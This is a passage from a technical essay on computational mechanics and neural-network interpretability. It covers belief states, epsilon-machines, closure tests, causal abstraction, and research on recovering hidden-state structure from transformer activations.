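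| Tokens seen | Chance that 0, 1 or R comes next in the pattern | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The three beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the one after. A network trained only on next-token prediction still benefits from distinguishing them, because the distinction improves its prediction one step later.

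A belief determines the forecast for every future, so two histories that lead to the same belief share a causal state. The converse can fail, because moving probability between two hidden states that behave identically changes the belief but no forecast. In the example, the observer eventually becomes certain of the position, and the three beliefs it can then hold correspond to the three recurrent causal states. In other processes, such as the earlier chain with an infinite macro machine, the beliefs never settle. That chain's table of chances that the state is b is a list of belief states.

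An ideal predictor's belief is closed because its update rule uses only the old belief and the new token. If two forecasters both know the current belief and the incoming token, the one who also knows the rest of the history can't predict the next belief any better.

### The machine that good predictors share

The causal states described so far belong to a process that nobody influences. If an agent acts on its surroundings, the outcomes y depend on its actions a as well. Two histories h and h′ of actions and outcomes then belong to the same input-output causal state if they give the same forecast for every possible course of action:

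$$p(y_{t:t+L}\mid h,a_{t:t+L})=p(y_{t:t+L}\mid h',a_{t:t+L})\quad\text{for all }L\text{ and all actions}.$$

Suppose a button switches a lamp on and off inside a closed box. Histories with odd and even numbers of presses belong to different states, because lifting the lid would show the lamp on in one case and off in the other. Someone who never lifts the lid sees the same closed box after every history, so an ordinary epsilon-machine built from those observations has one state.

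These states make up the epsilon-transducer of Barnett and Crutchfield. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove in *AI in a vat* (2025) that it is the smallest model of the surroundings that an agent could compute from the past alone. Merging states that behave alike reduces any other predictive model to it, including one whose states are beliefs over a hidden model. The same machine can therefore be read from any two networks that predict perfectly, even if they use different internal variables.

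The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine is easy to find, because a network that stored every token would also determine the causal state. Even smaller models exist if hidden states can have negative "probabilities". These models give the right probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can sample a sequence of hidden states from them. A network with a compact code might therefore use coordinates that don't correspond to the probability of anything.

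### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two hidden Markov models. The first, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities in a belief state, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the activations, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

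The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. No single layer of the transformer represented these states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). A closure test applied to one layer at a time would have missed the belief states. A transformer can also solve this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, as someone has shown by building one by hand.

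Later studies extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs, and notes that recurrent networks also represent beliefs linearly. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking text. A model trained on the text represented a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief, but a control model that had seen the eight states just as often scored only about 0.08 lower in R². The researchers attribute this difference to the first model's knowledge of how one state constrains the next, so most of the readable belief didn't depend on that knowledge.

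Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models without further training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions stopped improving after some thousands of letters, and linear maps could then recover beliefs about the hidden state from the activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

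These R² values need to be compared with a baseline, because in three of the four families of processes, R² was also surprisingly high on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Better evidence comes from two of the families, where the activations revealed the belief more accurately than the exact next-letter probabilities did. The outputs were less impressive, with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicting about as accurately as a predictor that remembers only three to five letters.

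### A readable belief may not be a working state

Suppose a linear map recovered the exact belief at every position. The update rule would then determine each reading from the previous one and the incoming token, so the readings would be closed on natural sequences whatever the network did internally. But the network might compute each belief by attending to earlier tokens, without using the belief at the previous position. Changing one belief would then have no effect on later ones, just as setting the bit Y had no effect in the section on interventions.

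An activation in a transformer influences later positions only through attention in higher layers, and the last layer has none above it. The fractal in the final residual stream can therefore affect the current prediction, but the network can't use it to compute the next belief. Any working state must be in an earlier layer. A recurrent network, by contrast, carries forward only its hidden state.

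Balcells and colleagues intervened by replacing the belief component of the activations at the last ten positions with beliefs from another sequence. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the output moved to the forecast that the new belief implied, often matching it about as closely as the unmodified model matched the correct forecast. Random beliefs had no such effect. This shows that the belief affects the current prediction, but not that it produces the next belief, because they changed the final position along with the earlier ones. They leave open whether the information the belief holds beyond the next-token forecast influences later predictions.

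Changing the beliefs in roughly the first third of the network also gave evidence against closure across layers. Later layers often restored the original forecast, except in the two Gemma models. They used the original belief, which was still present outside the altered component.

A direct test would change the belief at one position in a middle layer, leave all other positions alone, and check whether the belief at the next position changes as the update rule predicts.

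### Recovering a machine from activations

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) asks whether a belief can be simplified to a few discrete states. He first posted the study in May 2026, but the figures here come from a later revision with a new design and new main results.

He trained two-layer transformers on a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. He kept the transition law fixed and varied how clearly the symbols reveal the state. In the easy version, three of the states each emit a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time. He trained five networks with different random seeds for each of three versions, and all 15 predicted the next symbol almost as well as an ideal predictor.

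To recover states, he divided the activations from one set of sequences into four clusters and matched each cluster to the hidden state it fitted best. He then fixed the clusters, applied them to new sequences and counted the transitions between them. The transition error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between corresponding rows of the true and recovered transition matrices. A matrix with 1/4 in every entry would have an error of about 0.37.

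For the swap test, he replaced an activation with a donor from another sequence. The donor came either from the same recovered state or from a different one, and he measured how much the output probabilities changed. All values in the table are in nats:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
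| Transition error, shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Output change, donor from the same state | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Output change, donor from a different state | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Forecast gain from the last recovered state | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| Further gain from the state before that | 0.011 | 0.005 | None |

In the easy version, an untrained network with random weights gave nearly the same transition structure as the trained one, so the trained network's apparent success there is weak evidence that training produced the structure. Random weights presumably still pass recent symbols into the activations, and in the easy version those symbols almost determine the state. Training clearly helped only in the medium version. The same control undermines the evidence from beliefs, because a linear map read them from the trained activations with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93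 but did about as well on the untrained ones. Extracting sparse features with a small autoencoder left the transition error almost unchanged in the easy version and increased it in the other two.

The recovered states differ from the hidden ones. In the easy version, they matched the true state 49% of the time, and even an ideal predictor would be right only 56% of the time, because it must predict the state before receiving its symbol. Their transition law can therefore differ from that of the hidden chain, so even a perfect predictor may have a nonzero error. In the hard version, always guessing the most common state would be right about 37% of the time, compared with 38% for the ideal predictor. This leaves almost nothing for four discrete states to capture, although the network still predicts well.

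The swaps show that activations in the same recovered state are nearly interchangeable for the current output. In the easy version, a donor from a different state changed the output 27 times as much as one from the same state. Part of this difference is expected, because clustering groups activations that are already close together. If the study numbers the layers from zero, as is usual, the swaps took place after the last layer, so they couldn't have affected any later state.

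In a second intervention, X replaced the activation with the average activation of a chosen state and compared the output with that state's true symbol probabilities. In the easy version, the average for the correct state reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the correct and wrong averages gave nearly the same divergence (0.022 and 0.023).

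The last two rows of the table show whether the recovered states form a Markov chain. In the easy version, knowing the last state improves the forecast considerably, and adding the state before it gives a further improvement a tenth as large, so a first-order chain is a good approximation but not exact. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support describing the transformer's full computation as a first-order Markov process. Even an exactly Markov sequence wouldn't have established closure, as in the example of the two chains with the same macro record. Establishing closure would require comparing the forecast from the recovered state with the forecast from all the stored activations, given the same incoming token, and the study doesn't include this comparison.

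### Testing the tests

The control with random weights exposed a false positive because the correct answer was known. Méloux and colleagues also use cases with known answers to test measures of whether a high-level description is valid. Besides the six small models with planted errors described earlier, their benchmark has ten simulated systems with accepted high-level descriptions. These include a gas of interacting particles described by a gas law, individual predators and prey described by population equations, two models of heat flow, a gene network, electronic circuits, and a 1970s processor described by its logic gates or its instructions. For each system, the researchers also built invalid versions by altering the model, the translation between levels or the conditions.

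A measure had to score at most 0.10 on valid descriptions and at least 0.15 on invalid ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures that compare outputs couldn't reliably detect a wrong mechanism that produces the right output. Several information-theoretic measures gave high errors to valid descriptions. Measures based on causal abstraction best separated valid descriptions from invalid ones and applied to every system. For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough.

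Rare errors take longer to find. If a description is wrong for a fraction p of interventions, one needs about 3/p random trials for a 95% chance of finding the error, or 3,000 trials if it appears once in a thousand. An experiment with a transformer that ranks the numbers in a list confirmed that the number of trials grows this way. The false description was wrong only when the smallest number came first, which happens less often in longer lists.

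That transformer is the only one among the benchmark's ten systems, and a compiler generated its weights from a program, so the benchmark doesn't show how the measures perform on trained networks. Only the logic circuit and the gene network have low-level variables that the description omits, so the benchmark also provides little test of whether a description leaves out something important, which is the main worry with sparse features.

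Méloux and colleagues also state, without arguing for it, that epsilon-machines fall under the more general framework of causal abstraction. This is right in that one can write an epsilon-machine as a high-level causal model and test it by intervention. But an epsilon-machine built from observations may fail this test, as the two-state machine for the bit Y does when someone intervenes on Y alone. The frameworks also differ in that causal abstraction tests a proposed description, whereas computational mechanics constructs one from the process and proves that it is minimal.

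### From known processes to ordinary text

Nobody knows a hidden process that generates ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs to look for in a network trained on it. One can always write down such a process by allowing infinitely many hidden states, but that isn't a usable target. Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network would then have to compress the beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions the network would keep.

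The experiments with prompted language models only partly bridge this gap. The models are real, but the prompts are long strings of two or three letters, and Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could learn to predict well. The results show that a large model can track a simple hidden state when the prompt contains one, but not that it handles a legal contract or a conversation the same way, or that a small state machine would describe what it does there.

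Controlled studies are more informative about methods. A test that finds learned structure in an untrained network will give misleading results on a language model too, where the mistake would be harder to notice. For ordinary text, X recommends choosing a candidate state variable independently of the activations, keeping the final test examples separate from those used to find the states, and checking whether the visible context or the architecture alone explains the result. In a chess transcript, for example, the candidate could be the position on the board. The current position and the next move determine the next position, so the correct state can be computed at every step even though the process that chose the moves is unknown.

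## Does passing a closure test make a description the right one?

The position on the board is a closed description of a chess game. The list of all moves played so far is closed too, since the list and the next move determine the next list. A closure test therefore can't distinguish the two, although the position is much more compact and leaves out moves that no longer matter.

### Descriptions that pass automatically

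Some descriptions have a gap of zero for reasons that have little to do with the system. The full micro state passes because no finer detail could improve the forecast, and so does an encrypted copy. Constants, pure noise and duplicates of a closed level also pass.

A feature encoding passes if one can recover the whole activation from it. For example, suppose each entry u of an activation gets two features, max(0, u) and max(0, −u). Their difference is u, so the activation can be recovered from the features. For the Gemma vectors of 2,304 numbers, this gives 4,608 features, of which at most half are active at once. These features are equally closed whether the network is trained or has random weights. A low gap therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports how much of the activation the features discard.

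Quantities that never change also pass, but some of them are informative. Rosas and colleagues compare two cellular automata, each a ring of cells that hold 0 or 1 and update together. Under rule 150, a cell's new value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours together hold an odd number of 1s. Each old value counts towards three new ones, so the ring's parity (whether its number of 1s is odd or even) never changes. Under rule 60, the new value depends in the same way on the cell and only one neighbour. Each old value counts twice, so the parity is always even after the first update. From then on, parity carries no information about the starting state under rule 60, whereas it carries one bit under rule 150.

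Comparing epsilon-machines, as in the section on causal states, resolves most of these cases. It groups noise with constants and counts duplicates once. The encrypted micro state and the encoding with two features per entry have the same machine as the micro state, so they simplify nothing. That leaves the levels whose machines lie between the micro machine and the one-state machine, such as parity under rule 150, and there can be a great many of them.

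### A random walk with too many closed levels

The random walk on a network with communities, introduced in the section on lumpability, has three nested closed levels: the walker's node, its community and the size of its community. Suppose the network has two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, and links within a community have 100 times the weight of links between communities. At each step, the walker stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise follows a link chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The node then carries 3.08 bits of information about its own future, the community 1.93 bits and the community's size 0.52 bits.

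Rosas and colleagues prove that the information in a nested series of closed levels adds up. Here, each of the walker's steps can be pictured as choosing a community size, then a community of that size, then a node within it. These choices contribute 0.52, 1.41 and 1.15 bits.

But these are only three of the walk's closed levels. Any grouping of the nodes that keeps the communities separate is also closed, because the chance of moving to a group depends only on the group's size, the walker's community and whether the walker is already in the group. There are about 2 × 10⁵¹ such groupings. The walker is more likely to stay at its node than to move to any particular other node, so different groups always give different forecasts, and each level's machine has one state per group. Even if we count machines that differ only in their state names as the same, these levels still have about 37 billion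 different machines.

Rosas and colleagues show that closed levels form a *lattice*, a hierarchy in which any two members have a closest common member above them and another below. But two closed levels recorded together don't always give a closed level, so this lattice is not, in general, a sublattice of the lattice of all coarse-grainings, although they call it one. Suppose a system has three bits, a, b and h. At each step, a and h are fresh coin tosses, while b copies the new a if the old h was 0 and takes the opposite value if it was 1. Whatever the micro state, the next a and the next b are each fair coin tosses, so each bit is closed by itself. But the current h determines whether the next a and b will agree, so the pair has a gap of 1 bit. The closest closed level that includes both a and b must also include h. Similarly, two groups of features in a neural network could each be closed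 although their combination isn't.

### Choosing among closed levels

One way to choose a level is to compare how much it predicts with how much memory it needs. In Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory of causal states, a macro level is emergent if its *predictive efficiency* is higher than the micro level's. Predictive efficiency is the information a process carries about its own future divided by the entropy of its causal states.

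| Level of the walk | Values | Memory (bits) | Information about its own future (bits) | Predictive efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 80 | 6.27 | 3.08 | 49% |
| Community | 5 | 2.09 | 1.93 | 92% |
| Community size | 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 88% |

The community level has the highest efficiency of the three, which matches the intuition that communities are the natural units of this network. However, a fourth closed level, which merges the two small communities and keeps the three large ones separate, has an efficiency only about a hundredth of a percentage point lower. Efficiency also can't replace a closure test, because it depends only on the macro record. The two chains in the second section have the same macro record and therefore the same efficiency, but only one of them is closed at the macro level.

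A description can also have a high efficiency when its coarse-graining takes a lot of computation. Suppose a deterministic computer will print "yes" or "no" after an hour of calculation, with no further input. Let Z be the answer it will print. Z is a function of the present micro state and never changes, so it has a gap of zero, the simplest possible law and an efficiency of 100%. But the only way to find Z from the micro state may be to run the program for an hour, in which case all the computing happens in the coarse-graining rather than in the macro law.

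According to Rosas and colleagues, David Wolpert and co-authors weigh how well the macro level predicts against how much computation the coarse-graining requires. This favours the community, which you can look up in a list of 80 nodes, over the computer's eventual answer. But someone has to decide how much extra computation a given gain in accuracy is worth, and a hospital and a video game studio might reasonably decide differently.

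Another criterion is usefulness for control. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a system resembles software to the extent that one can control it at a given scale at a reasonable thermodynamic cost. This criterion favours levels that living things can set with little energy, such as the temperature of a glass of water. The computer's eventual answer also does badly by this criterion, since setting it means finding a micro state that leads to the desired answer.

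The best level also depends on the question. Rosas and colleagues discuss simulations of refugees moving between locations, in which the number of people at each location is closed under certain conditions. An aid agency planning supplies for camps needs these numbers and, under those conditions, can simulate them without tracking individuals. Someone looking for a missing relative needs the individual level even when the numbers are closed.

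### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers once hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a single correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of features that don't divide into simpler ones. They tested eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

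Completeness was tested by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing. Features that pointed in a direction unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

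The researchers tested whether features divide further by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This autoencoder rewrote each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. The feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions related to scientists, Germany and famous people. These combinations accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

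A missing feature can leave a closure gap, as in the section on interference, but combining features need not affect the gap. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger one is sparser because each object activates one feature instead of two. But each set of features determines the other, so if one is closed, so is the other, and closure gives no reason to prefer either.

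Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and none of the largest dictionaries. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, but the evidence suggests that making autoencoders larger will not find them.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Dictionaries at least limit the form that a description can take. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction without such limits. They allowed any invertible map to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variables of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, there is a map that matches the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce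 different activations and that the layer can produce every possible output.

The four-bit circuit from the section on interventions shows how this can happen. Its variable $B_1$ records whether the first two bits are equal, $B_2$ records whether the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. Suppose a network has memorised the answers for all 16 inputs and never computes $B_1$ or $B_2$. Each input has its own activation, so we can label the activations with four coordinates: $B_1$, the first bit, $B_2$ and the third bit. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0. If we change the $B_1$ coordinate to 0 and translate back, we get the activation for a different input, 0, 1, 0, 1. The intervention produces the output the circuit predicts, 1, because that is the network's memorised answer for the new input.

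The same network also matches a different algorithm, which compares the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. For bits, both algorithms output 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a successful match doesn't show which comparisons the network makes, or whether it makes any.

Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on real networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the recipient's name. Maps for language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy under interchange interventions, even though such models can't do the task. The proof requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes, but this score counts only the outputs after an intervention. As the language models were trained, however, simpler maps were enough for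 a perfect score.

A closure test of a fixed set of features avoids this problem, because the experimenter can't adjust the translation to fit. A search over all possible coarse-grainings doesn't, because one of them is the answer that the network will eventually give. That answer is a function of the activation at each layer, and it stays the same from one layer to the next. This coarse-graining is closed even in a network with random weights, and it would pass every swap test, because if two activations at one layer lead to the same answer, so do the activations they produce at the next layer.

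### Restricting the maps and demanding generalisation

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids their result, but point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity and that some networks store information nonlinearly. Allowing more flexible maps makes the test easier to pass, and there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Geiger and colleagues replied in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable represented nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

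*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. More expressive maps increase the risk. In one grammar test, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural when such maps were used. Finding an imitation doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the network may represent it nonlinearly. The paper recommends harder tasks, and more expressive maps when simple ones fail.

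Another remedy is to require each high-level variable to have its own block of low-level variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented, so we must also specify the blocks. But once we relabel the memorising network's activations, each variable has its own coordinate, so this condition is informative only if we also restrict the relabelling.

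Geiger and colleagues partly defend even the unrestricted result. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. But they note that the proof also gives a method for controlling a network in terms of the algorithm's variables, one variable at a time. If control is the hallmark of a causal explanation, as it is for Woodward, this is a positive finding. They accept that the required interventions may be too complicated to find or carry out.

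They add that people usually also want an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs, and these predictions do distinguish algorithms. Suppose the circuit's inputs can also take the value 2, and the new input is 0, 1, 0, 2. The first two values differ and so do the last two, so the original algorithm outputs 1. The alternative finds that the first and third values are equal but the second and fourth are not, so it outputs 0. The memorising network has no stored answer for this input. Geiger and colleagues cite research by Huang and co-authors in which finding causal variables with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

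Requiring a description to generalise doesn't exclude every artificial one either. A network's eventual answer, treated as a variable, generalises perfectly, because one can compute it for any new input by running the network. The objection to it is still how much computation the coarse-graining requires.

### Is closure the mark of a real level?

McKenzie makes closure the condition for a well-defined level of nature and describes each level as having its own entities, laws and methods. There are good reasons to treat closure as the mark of a real level: for a given coarse-graining, it depends on the system and not on anyone's preference, and it explains how chemists can work without particle physics. On this view, a system can have several real levels, so there is no need to choose a best one. Rosas and colleagues go further and treat causal closure as sufficient for a level to count as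 software, although they present this as a pragmatic choice.

If passing a closure test were enough to make a level real, we would have to accept too much as real. The walk on 80 nodes would have at least 2 × 10⁵¹ real levels, and an answer that a computer hasn't yet worked out would be a real level of the computer.

The alternative is to treat closure as one desirable property among several, alongside simplicity, ease of computation, information and control. This fits scientific practice, where most levels are only approximately closed. A description of the body in terms of organs is useful even though a single genetic mutation can upset its predictions. A nearly closed level whose coarse-graining is easy to compute may be a better choice than an exactly closed level that nobody can compute. The drawback is that people with different aims may disagree about which level is right, and no fact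 about the system will resolve their disagreement.

The second view is more convincing about which description to use, because closure can't rule out the eventual answer as a description. But the other properties can't substitute for closure. A level with a large gap isn't self-contained, however simple it is, and anyone who relies on it gives up forecasts that the micro level could have provided.

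Closure may also have little to do with emergence in the sense McKenzie prefers. He defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the individual parts don't. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom isn't. He discusses closure among the more subjective characteristics that people associate with emergence, and says nobody has established whether these are necessary or sufficient for novelty. Two earlier examples suggest that exact closure is neither. In the system of two independent bits that never change, the first bit is closed but isn't novel, because it is one of the parts. In the ring of six magnetic spins, the energy is novel, because it comes from pairs of neighbours and no single spin has it, but it isn't closed.
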